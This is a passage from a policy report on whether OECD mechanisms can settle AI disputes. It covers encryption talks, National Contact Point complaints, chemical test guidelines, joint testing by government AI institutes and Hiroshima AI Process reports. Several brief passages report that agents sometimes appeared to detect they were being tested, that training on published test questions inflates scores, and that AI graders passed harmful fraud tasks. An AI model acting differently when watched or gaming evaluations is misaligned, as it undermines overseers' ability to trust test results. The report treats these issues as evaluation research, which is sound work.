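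Nearly everyone could find something to like or dislike in the guidelines. A European Commission analyst told Markoff that anybody could interpret parts of them in their own way. Rotenberg told Markoff that the OECD had explicitly rejected the American proposal. Stewart Baker, who had served on the American delegation, conceded that the delegation had probably done better at "raising consciousness" than at winning an endorsement. Young (1997) forwarded a news report in which a lawyer for Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, called an earlier draft unhelpful because it didn't endorse free-market policies strongly enough.

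The OECD had identified the right things to weigh, but it left each government to work out how insecure or expensive key escrow would be. Two months later, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists addressed that question in a report on the risks of key recovery. They concluded, in the W3C's summary, that such systems are inherently less secure and more costly.

The United States dropped key escrow around late 1997, by Jarvis and Martin's chronology. They interviewed about a dozen officials, executives, campaigners and academics of the period, and they conclude that the decisive factor was industry's argument that the policy would hold back American technology companies abroad. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that some of their sources had reputations to defend. They also discuss an earlier study in which Pednekar-Magal and Shields put more weight on opposition in Congress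 and suggested that widespread foreign support might have persuaded Congress. If so, the failure at the OECD helped end key escrow by denying the administration an argument it had hoped to use.

The division among governments is enough to explain the OECD result, although the change from "should" to "may" is what the privacy campaigners wanted and the emphasis on markets is close to what business asked for. Finland or Denmark alone could have stopped an endorsement of key escrow, and the United States or Britain could have stopped a text that condemned it. A sentence allowing both policies was the most that all 29 members at the time could accept. If every government had agreed with Washington, nothing in the OECD's rules would have let EPIC or Netscape prevent an endorsement.

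Business and privacy groups probably influenced governments' positions more before the talks in Paris than during them. German companies, for example, spoke out against new restrictions, and the Economics Ministry took the same side. The groups were therefore partly responsible for the split, but lobbying at home could have produced it without advisory seats at the OECD.

The guidelines are still in force. The OECD reviewed them for the fifth time in 2024 and plans to include them in a joint review in 2027 (OECD, 2024). Their survival is weak evidence that the OECD was right, because a text that permits either policy is very hard to prove wrong.

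### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD comes closer to adjudication when someone complains about a specific company. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to business on subjects such as human rights, employment and consumer protection. Each of the 52 governments that have signed up to them runs a National Contact Point, or NCP, which handles complaints about companies operating in or from its country. A union, a campaign group or an individual can file a complaint.

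If a complaint involves several countries, their NCPs first agree on which will lead. The lead NCP makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. If they do, it offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation. It then publishes a final statement, with any agreement or recommendations, and is expected to check later whether the company has acted on them. Some NCPs also issue a determination on whether the company observed the Guidelines. All but eight NCPs include stakeholders somewhere in their structures, though governments remain responsible for the NCPs.

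According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record. Individuals filed 71% of them. Among the cases that NCPs closed that year, they had accepted 86% of those from non-governmental organisations and 63% of those from unions, but only 39% of those from individuals. The union figure is based on eight cases.

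NCPs closed 56 cases. They rejected 26 at the initial assessment, and seven of the other 30 ended in agreement. The most common reason for failing to agree was that the company refused mediation. NCPs issued determinations in seven of the 23 cases without agreement, all against the company. Only seven NCPs issued any determinations in closed cases over three years, so a complainant's chance of getting one may depend on which country's NCP handles the case.

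The concluded cases took an average of 883 days, or about 29 months, compared with the recommended 12 to 14 months. At that rate, a complaint filed in December 2026 about an AI model would end in about May 2029. The loser can't appeal to the OECD on the substance of the case. A government, BIAC, TUAC or OECD Watch can ask the OECD's Investment Committee whether an NCP handled a case properly, but the committee does not judge the company's conduct.

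The limited follow-up so far suggests that companies comply unevenly. NCPs followed up on their recommendations in six cases in 2025. Two companies had carried them out in full, two had carried out none, and the NCPs drew no conclusion in the other two cases.

The most relevant case concerns Uber's algorithms. In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers complained to the Dutch NCP about drivers' pay, their safety and how the company blocked or deactivated their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, so the NCP examined the complaint itself. It published its findings in May 2025, just over four years after the filing.

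The NCP found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and drivers' ability to challenge a decision. It pointed to the risks of algorithmic decision-making and to alleged racial bias. It also faulted Uber's checks on whether drivers earned a living wage and the way Uber consulted them. These findings mostly concern whether Uber's procedures were adequate. The OECD's summary still describes the racial bias as alleged, so the NCP could fault Uber without determining how often the software made mistakes or whether it made more about some groups of drivers.

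An NCP could handle a complaint against a frontier developer in the same way. Suppose a hospital workers' union complained that a developer had released a model skilled at hacking without considering the risk to hospitals. The NCP could ask whether the developer had looked for the danger, consulted the people at risk and acted on what it learned. It would be much less able to judge whether the developer had measured the model's hacking ability correctly, unless it hired experts and the developer gave them the data.

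In another case, the parties agreed on an expert study but still disagreed about what the company owed the people affected. Campaign groups complained to Norway's NCP in 2021 about the telecoms company Telenor, which was selling its business in Myanmar, because they feared what would happen to people's digital data under the new owner. In mediation, the parties agreed on an independent study of the country's communications technology. They later fell out, partly over a proposed scheme to help people whose data put them at risk, and cancelled a further session on the study. The NCP ruled against Telenor in December 2025.

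Thirteen of the complaints filed in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies. The sector's share of complaints was nearly double its historical average. In its account of the year's casework, the OECD names companies including Uber, Telenor and the clothing retailer Shein, but no frontier developer. The American NCP would probably handle a complaint from abroad about an American developer, since the home country's NCP led two-thirds of comparable cases that closed in 2025.

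In January 2026 two committees of the OECD (2026) approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how companies that develop or use AI can find and deal with the harm it may cause. Australia's contact point, AusNCP, calls it the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). Campaigners and unions had spent two years pressing for stronger text, and OECD Watch complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the result fails to identify many of the risks.

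The guidance helps apply the existing Guidelines and doesn't create a new right to complain. The drivers had filed their complaint about Uber's algorithms almost five years before the guidance appeared. But it may make AI complaints easier to argue, because a union can now compare what a developer did with steps that governments have endorsed specifically for AI. The OECD says only that the NCPs' role in AI cases "may continue to evolve".

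### Does labour's seat improve technical judgement?

The Uber case is the best support in the OECD's recent record for the argument that workers notice things auditors miss. Drivers can describe what happens when an app locks them out, what reason they get and whether anybody answers an appeal. Uber's logs may not show that a driver never understood the decision or that an appeals process did not work in practice. Drivers' accounts are therefore directly relevant to whether a safeguard works.

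It doesn't settle every technical question in the case. To find out whether the software wrongly deactivated more drivers of one race than another, an investigator would need the company's records for a large number of drivers. Individual accounts could justify investigating the question and might show which records to request, but they couldn't establish the rate of wrongful deactivation.

The drivers were also complainants, and they didn't need TUAC's advisory seat to make their case. It is harder to find an example of TUAC using the seat to bring in evidence that others lacked. TUAC's 2018 call for compulsory testing looks sensible in hindsight, but an engineer or a consumer group could have made it too. In the encryption dispute, the important technical evidence came from cryptographers, and unions don't appear in the main accounts.

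Unions still have reasons to keep the seat. Their claim to a say on acceptable risk doesn't depend on superior knowledge, and they plainly had something to contribute to the AI Principles on employment. But there is little evidence so far that their presence improves technical judgement.

It might be truer of frontier AI, where the workers with the most useful evidence would be the engineers who run the developers' safety tests or the contractors who grade a model's answers. TUAC could draw on what they know only if some of them belonged to its unions and were free to talk. The OECD's confidentiality rule would also restrict what TUAC could share with those members. Participants in the OECD's AI expert groups may not release material to anyone without specific authorisation from its source. A union delegate who received a developer's test logs would need the developer's permission to show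 them to a member who might spot a mistake.

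## How the OECD agrees on chemical safety tests

The OECD has a better record with chemicals than with encryption, and the main difference is that governments agree on how to test for a hazard before they argue about a particular product. The OECD has developed Test Guidelines since 1981 and now has more than 160 methods for measuring things such as how quickly a substance breaks down in the environment and whether it makes rats infertile. Regulators use the results to decide whether a company may sell a chemical, and on what conditions.

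### From a proposal to a guideline

National coordinators run the system. The OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme* lists them, and most work for health, environment or chemicals agencies. They represent the OECD's members and several other countries, such as India and Brazil. They choose which proposed methods to develop, nominate scientists to work on them and approve the finished guidelines, usually at one meeting each April. They decide by consensus, so a government with serious doubts can delay a draft by another year.

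Before approving a method, the coordinators want evidence that it predicts the harm regulators care about and gives the same result in different laboratories. The organisers check for consistent results by running a ring trial, in which several laboratories perform the same test on the same samples.

One such test uses gill cells from rainbow trout. Laboratories expose the cells to a chemical and measure how many survive to estimate how poisonous it is to fish, without killing any. In the ring trial, six laboratories tested the same six chemicals, although five had never worked with these cells before. Results typically varied by about 31% between laboratories, and by about 16% when one laboratory repeated the test. Errors of this size couldn't make a deadly chemical look harmless, because the most poisonous of the six was thousands of times more potent than the least.

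According to the OECD's *Test Guidelines*, validation specialists reviewed the evidence and the comments on the draft in October 2020. The draft went to the national coordinators in April 2021, and the OECD adopted it that June.

Often nobody wants to pay for ring trials. The National Toxicology Program, a US government research body, reports that in January 2023 the coordinators called for "urgent mobilisation" of resources to test new methods outside the laboratories that invented them. The shortage of resources is holding back methods that could replace animal tests.

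Outside groups can take part from an early stage. Business (through BIAC), environmental groups and the International Council on Animal Protection (ICAPO) all contribute expertise. *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) explains that ICAPO's members co-lead projects, join the expert discussions, comment on drafts and attend the April meeting as invited experts. This probably gives them more influence over the details than attending only the final meeting would. A group that loses an argument can also press for a revision later, and *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025) counted 56 updates in June 2025. The OECD's list of contributors doesn't mention trade unions, although factory and farm workers are often the most exposed to the chemicals.

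### One study for every regulator

In 1981 the OECD Council made a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under an OECD guideline and follows Good Laboratory Practice, the other governments must accept its data when they assess the chemical (OECD, *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report*, 2021). Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997.

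Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules about how a laboratory plans a study, keeps its records and stores its samples. It lets an inspector reconstruct what the laboratory did, but it doesn't guarantee that the study addressed a sensible question. American regulators introduced such rules in the late 1970s, after they discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated results.

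Governments that accept the same data can still regulate differently. If a study finds that a pesticide harms rats at high doses, one country might ban it and another might let farmers spray it if they wear gloves, and neither would be breaking the rules. Governments have in effect settled disputes about test methods in advance, but they still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They can also interpret the same study differently, so some factual disputes remain.

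*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (OECD, 2019) estimates that the OECD's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, with Mutual Acceptance of Data a major source of the savings. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, this is €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs. Companies also need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals.

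These figures come largely from surveys of governments and the chemical industry, which both have reasons to like the system. They also include savings from computer models that predict a chemical's properties. The OECD's earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was about €177 million a year, but it left out products such as disinfectants, so part of the increase comes from counting more products. Still, the estimated savings are about 36 times the programme's costs, so they would exceed those costs even if the OECD had overstated them tenfold.

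### When to breed a second generation of rats

Guideline 443, the extended one-generation reproductive toxicity study, was harder to agree on. Regulators had long relied on a two-generation study, in which laboratories dose rats with a chemical, breed them, and then dose and breed their offspring. Each study used about 3,200 animals, according to *3S*, a review of toxicology. Researchers who reviewed old studies increasingly doubted that regulators needed the data from the second generation.

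In 2006 a project at ILSI-HESI, a scientific institute with substantial industry funding, published a proposal to stop breeding after one generation of offspring in most cases but examine those animals much more thoroughly. The OECD adopted a version of it as Guideline 443 in 2011. Laboratories put 25 males and 25 females in each dose group, then raise their offspring to adulthood and examine their organs, hormones and sperm. They can add groups of offspring to look for damage to the developing brain and immune system. Without those groups, *3S* puts the total at about 1,400 animals.

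A 2011 analysis of 498 older studies addressed the factual question of how often the second generation reveals a hazard that the first one didn't, and concluded that it very rarely provides critical information. The new design spares about 1,800 animals per chemical but leaves some risk of missing a hazard, and no analysis of old data can determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

In Guideline 443, the coordinators left the decision about a second generation to the regulators who will use the results, based on what they already know about the chemical. The OECD published guidance in 2011 on which findings during a study should lead a laboratory to breed a second generation, but the guidance described only American and Canadian practice.

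European governments could not agree either, and the question went to the European Commission. A 2015 regulation, adopted nine years after the original proposal, made the extended study the standard in EU chemicals law. It still requires a second generation if consumers or professional users are significantly exposed to the chemical and there is a particular warning sign, such as evidence that it disrupts hormones.

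Regulators also differ over how long to dose the parents before mating them. The guideline's minimum is two weeks, but *Review of the state of science* notes that authorities sometimes require ten, which is roughly how long a rat takes to produce mature sperm. The tests on the brain and immune system are also contentious, because they cancel out much of the saving in animals and work. The OECD revised the guideline in 2012 and 2018, and Bichlmaier (2024) was still comparing effects in different generations for the European Chemicals Agency in *Differences in endocrine and reproductive responses to substance exposure across generations*.

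All these options weaken Mutual Acceptance of Data. A regulator has to accept the data a company sends, but it can still find them insufficient and ask for more. A company that leaves out the second generation because one authority doesn't need it may have to run another study for an authority that does.

Even so, regulators use data from studies that follow Guideline 443. *Update of the safety assessment of N,N‐bis(2‐hydroxyethyl)alkyl(C8‐C18)amines*, a European assessment of chemicals in plastic food packaging, draws on one such study from 2023. The laboratory chose doses based on a smaller trial, then gave rats 10, 30 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The public version blacks out the chemical's batch number and purity, so outsiders know less than the regulators about what the rats received.

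### Studies that don't follow a guideline

Regulators who have to accept guideline studies may come to trust them too much. In 2009 the biologist John Peterson Myers and a large group of colleagues made this complaint about bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in some plastics. American and European regulators had given two industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice much more weight than a large body of academic studies, many of which had found harm at low doses. Myers's group argued that good record-keeping doesn't make a test sensitive, and that academic researchers were using newer methods to look for effects the standard tests missed.

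The toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, who had led both industry-funded studies, replied that academic experiments usually serve a different purpose. Many used few animals, tested a single dose, or injected BPA, which people mostly swallow. Such experiments can reveal an effect but are a poor basis for deciding how much a person can safely consume. Tyl's own studies used many more animals and a wide range of doses.

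Tyl's reply explains why regulators want guideline studies, but it doesn't justify ignoring other studies. Mutual Acceptance of Data allows governments to use additional evidence. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily limit for BPA by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of an effect on immune cells that academic researchers had found in mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected to the authority's methods and proposed a limit a thousand times higher, even though both bodies had access to the published research.

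### Government institutes compare their AI tests

Government AI institutes have begun something similar outside the OECD. Their network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China belongs to neither this network nor the group of chemicals coordinators.

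The first exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes came closest to a ring trial. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the scores they recorded on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

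The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could produce. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British score of 94.8%.

The institutes also tested the model on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, so a model may invent one. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. For this test, the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the others used basic ones.

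Debugging could fix the maths scores because the institutes hadn't meant to test different things, but it could not show which reading score was right. The British score may better reflect what a casual user gets, and the American score what a determined user could get. An evaluator worried about misuse would normally want the higher score, since criminals can also refine their prompts.

In the second exercise, the institutes ran tests in different languages (*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2025). In the third, they tested agents for fraud and for leaking sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran all the main tests itself, and the other countries helped to translate the tasks and grade the results, so this was not a ring trial.

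The grading was itself a problem. Two AI models also graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both judged it harmless to ask an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. In other cases, an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure, but some of the AI graders counted it as a pass.

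Humans also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. More careful grading wouldn't resolve this, because people disagree about what the agent ought to do. The institutes recommend agreeing on such cases before the test, much as the chemicals coordinators do.

The British, Australian and EU institutes ran a separate set of hacking tests on two other models, starting from common settings and changing them one at a time. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing individual software tools made a significant difference. Letting the models write more than a million tokens (fragments of words) barely helped, although a length limit had affected the maths scores in 2024. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

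These results suggest that a guideline for AI tests wouldn't have to fix every setting, but also that nobody can tell in advance which settings matter for a new model. Repeating the tests certainly matters. When a model attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times, it had both successes and failures on 45 of them. The published fraud and leakage results come from a single run per model and language.

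In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start and to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, though they may prompt models differently to find out the most each one can do. It also advises against "saturated" tests, on which all the best models score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them.

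The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It therefore leaves out nearly everything AISI and Anthropic disagreed about after the July 2026 incident, and the best way to find out whether a model helps novices make a virus.

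Some of this may come later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next, and that companies and civil society groups joined its meeting in Seoul this year. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) have run another joint test, of whether agents expose private data during ordinary work without being attacked.

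### What chemicals have that AI models lack

A laboratory can keep a sealed sample of a chemical and test it again years later, but developers can change or withdraw an online-only model, so an evaluator may never be able to repeat a disputed test. Downloadable models avoid this problem and have one advantage over chemicals, which is that everyone can have an identical copy. But the three institutes had access to the same version of Llama and still got different scores. Prompts, settings and the surrounding software affect what a model does, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats them as part of what an evaluator is measuring.

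The OECD can also publish every detail of Guideline 443 without changing how a pesticide performs on the test. But AI developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score better than it would on new ones. The network advises evaluators to reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, but the more they keep private, the harder it is for another laboratory to check their work. Models can also detect that they are being tested, as both agents in the fraud and leakage exercise sometimes appeared to do.

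Toxicologists have had decades to agree on what to look for. Two laboratories may count slightly different numbers of live pups, but they agree on what a live pup is. AI evaluators don't yet have an equally clear definition of cheating or of safe handling of personal data.

The OECD also took five years to move Guideline 443 from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the institutes would have had to propose a guideline in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to adopt it now. They finished their 2026 guidance about 20 months after founding the network, but it gives general advice and does not prescribe a particular test.

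Chemical companies have a strong financial reason to want common tests, because they must submit safety data to sell many of their products and don't want to pay for the same study twice. Most governments don't require frontier developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model, so developers have less to gain from common tests. That could change if more governments demand tests and each designs its own.

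The OECD has no equivalent of Mutual Acceptance of Data for AI. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities to help policymakers judge what AI might do in education and work, which the OECD presents as an alternative to relying on benchmark scores alone. They don't oblige one government to accept another's results. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026), a proposal on the OECD's website, argues that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, because either the scores are inflated or the test conditions are unrealistic. The proposal carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's views. Tiedrich argues that better tests would be useful both to countries that make them compulsory and to countries that leave them voluntary. Mutual Acceptance of Data similarly lets governments share evidence while keeping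 their own rules.

Good Laboratory Practice might be easier to copy than the Test Guidelines. An inspector could check that an evaluator had fixed its settings in advance, kept every transcript and reported the failed runs, without publishing any of the test questions. Regulators in other countries would then have good reason to believe that the evaluator had run the test it described, though they would still have to judge for themselves whether it was the right test.

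## What the Hiroshima reporting framework can and cannot establish

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other frontier developers already use it to tell the OECD how they test their models. The OECD publishes the answers as the companies write them, and no inspector checks them. A report is therefore good evidence of what a company was willing to tell the public on a given date, but much weaker evidence of what the company did.

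### From the G7 code to a published report

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, traces the framework to the G7's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct that encourages developers to take 11 actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping to develop technical standards. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how companies applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it that summer with comments from industry, academics and civil society, and launched it in February 2025.

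The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Each section lists the actions in the code that it covers, and the eight questions on identifying and evaluating risks relate to four of the 11 actions. Most questions are open, so a company can write one line or several pages about how it tests a model before moving it beyond development. It then ticks a box to confirm that the information is accurate at the time, to the best of its knowledge. A company doesn't break that promise if it changes its practice a month later or makes an honest mistake.

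OECD staff check whether a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD then publishes the full report under the company's name. It also tells companies to leave out anything confidential or proprietary, which makes sense for a public website but excludes the transcripts and test logs that an adjudicator would need for most disputes about a model.

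The OECD also looks for patterns across the reports. In September 2025 its *How are AI developers managing risks* drew on reports from 20 organisations. Its *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* lists ten findings, including that organisations building highly capable models had set capability thresholds for extra safeguards, and that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole. These findings describe groups of companies. OECD staff don't assess the substance of the reports, so they had no basis for deciding whether a particular developer's model had crossed its threshold, or whether the threshold was in the right place.

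### The power to delist a company

The OECD's one sanction is to remove a company from its HAIP Brand list, which shows participating companies and their logos. It may do so if the company isn't based in an eligible country, hasn't reported for over a year, or doesn't respond in time to a request for an extra submission. It may also do so after a finding that the company gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report.

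Delisting for inaccuracy would be close to adjudication, because somebody would first have to decide whether a named company's report was accurate. The rules don't identify who would decide. If an evaluator discovered that a developer had released a model without the outside testing described in its report, the evaluator could write to the OECD, but the rules contain no complaints procedure, no deadline for an answer, and no right for the developer to reply or appeal.

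An OECD official who wanted to pursue the accusation would have some leverage, since the OECD can ask a company for supporting information that the company won't publish. But the evaluator would probably do better to file a complaint with a National Contact Point, which at least has a procedure for handling it, and attach the report as evidence of what the developer had claimed.

Being removed from the OECD's web page is also a mild punishment. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider HAIP reports when choosing suppliers, partners or projects to fund. If they did, a delisted company might lose contracts, and the OECD would need a much fairer procedure than it has now.

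The OECD seems to apply even its simplest rule loosely. Companies must report at least every 12 months, but nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had published no new report by late November 2026. Their old reports were still on the OECD's website. The OECD may have been lenient because it was replacing the questionnaire for part of that time. Some of its announcements also encourage companies to report each year rather than require it.

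### The first round of reports

Accounts of the first round give its size as 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports, depending on the date. Nineteen organisations had filed by 23 April 2025, and the OECD published their reports at the start of May. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, became the twentieth on 28 May, in time for the OECD's September analysis. Four more reports had arrived by 18 November, bringing the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied. The Indian company Infosys added the twenty-fifth on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the September analysis covered all 25, which can't be right because five arrived after it came out.

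Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, received 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who designed the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at companies that develop or use AI. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results may not represent the wider AI community. Their reading of the reports is stronger evidence, since anyone can repeat it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties softened the study little, if at all, since its findings on comparability and verification are unflattering to the companies.

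The shortest report, from a small German consultancy, was nine pages, and the longest, from Microsoft, was 60. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers, which put AI systems to use. Thirteen described only company-wide practices, ten described both company-wide practices and particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two companies' safeguards might therefore find a general policy in one report and the safeguards for a single model in the other.

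Verification was even harder. Most organisations didn't clearly separate practices they already followed from ones they were planning or trying out. They described red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but rarely gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because many of the OECD's questions asked whether a company did something without asking for details. Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the developers with the most public scrutiny and the most staff to write a full answer gave less detail and relied on links to their own documents.

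These findings make it hard to confirm the more optimistic view in OECD (2025) that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. The methods may well be improving, but if a report doesn't distinguish plans from current practice, readers can't tell whether the company has improved its testing or only the description of its plans.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of their reports an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what the auditor found. This would probably help an adjudicator more than asking for longer answers, because a confirmed claim about one test is more useful in a dispute than a long, unconfirmed description of a company's approach to testing.

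### OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same question

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first reports on 15 April 2025. Both companies had to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes outside testing in several paragraphs. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to various versions of the model for several months. The report also names the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside testers, and links to some of their results for o1.

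The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence directing readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. In a PDF copy of the hub, apparently from an earlier date, Anthropic describes tests for problems such as deception and jailbreaking, and mentions outside experts and independent evaluators.

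Anthropic has since revised the hub. Its *Voluntary Commitments* section, which most of Anthropic's answers rely on, now discusses SB 53, an AI safety law that California enacted in September 2025. Anyone who follows the report's directions today will therefore read something different from what Anthropic vouched for in April 2025. The OECD checks that a company's links work when the company files its report, but that check doesn't preserve the linked pages.

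In their reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to use outside testers, and OpenAI names four. Both also answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The length of the reports, 30 pages for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic, is not a good measure of openness, partly because Anthropic's refers readers to its separately published system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes the model and its safety tests.

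Readers can't tell from the answers which company tested its models more thoroughly. A hundred red teamers might find fewer problems than ten very good ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose in its answer how many serious problems its red teamers found or whether any delayed the launch.

The "several months" of access is also ambiguous because it covers versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work. Testers may have had much less time with the version that OpenAI released. If an evaluator accused OpenAI of rushing the final tests, the report would not be enough to settle the dispute. An adjudicator would also need to know when each tester received the final version and what OpenAI changed afterwards.

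The reports are no better at settling disputes about thresholds. OpenAI says that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the company can deploy it. An evaluator could agree with OpenAI about the score and the safeguards but still think the remaining risk was too large. They would be disagreeing about what counts as "sufficiently", which OpenAI doesn't define in the report.

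OpenAI describes its methods in more detail when asked about the measurements it uses. These measurements include how often its software flags a model's output, differences in performance between demographic groups, and expert judgment. OpenAI sensibly warns that changes to a model can make old risk scores unreliable and that the same behaviour may be acceptable in one product but not in another. But the answer contains no scores, so an outsider couldn't check whether OpenAI had followed its own advice.

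### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), version 2.0 is simpler for small companies and covers newer technology such as AI agents. Companies also state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, which should make it easier to compare companies in the same role.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now combines checkboxes with space for an explanation in many of its questions. One box is for independent third-party red teaming, and a company that ticks it can also indicate whether a national AI institute took part. If OpenAI and Anthropic had filled it in in April 2025, a reader could have seen that both used outside testers without having to search Anthropic's website. The reader still wouldn't have known which company's testers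 were better or had more time.

The most useful addition for an adjudicator may be a question about how a company decides to deploy a model. The OECD asks who has the authority to decide, what evidence they need, who must approve the decision and which safeguards must be in place. A full answer would help a panel decide whom to question and which documents to request. It might also show that a developer had skipped a step in its own procedure.

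The OECD also asks companies how they decide when a severe risk would be "unreasonable" if they didn't reduce it. It doesn't define the word, and neither does its 2019 Recommendation on AI. A company without formal thresholds can describe its policies or decision-making process instead. An evaluator comparing two developers' answers could spot a dispute over thresholds early, but the framework provides no way to decide which developer is right.

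Some of the boxes could mislead readers even when a company ticks them truthfully. One set, on security during testing, includes isolating the test environment and restricting internet access. A developer might do both in its own laboratories while an outside evaluator tests the same model with open internet access, as UK AISI did before the July 2026 incident. Readers could then wrongly assume that the developer's accurate answer covers all testing of the model.

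The OECD published 31 reports under the new version on 2 October 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google filed again, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to complete a report, but neither had published one by 19 November. Meta and xAI have not filed in either round, nor has any Chinese developer.

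Much of the growth came from organisations that don't build frontier models. Nine of the 31 were French, compared with none in 2025, probably because the OECD launched the new version in Paris during France's presidency of the G7. Four more organisations, none of them a frontier developer, had joined by 19 November. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says a fuller analysis will cover all reports received by 15 January 2027.

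In *Governing agentic AI*, OECD staff examined what the 31 organisations reported about agents and found that 26 build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

Only eight of the 26 organisations described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This gap matters because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do harm that the same model couldn't do in a chat window. But some of the six organisations that reported no specific practices may still have them, and some of the 20 that reported practices may not follow them well.

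The totals also give each of the 31 organisations the same weight. These include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD would learn more about how frontier developers manage agents by comparing five or six of their reports closely than by averaging them with reports from a school and a transport operator.

### The case for reporting without verification

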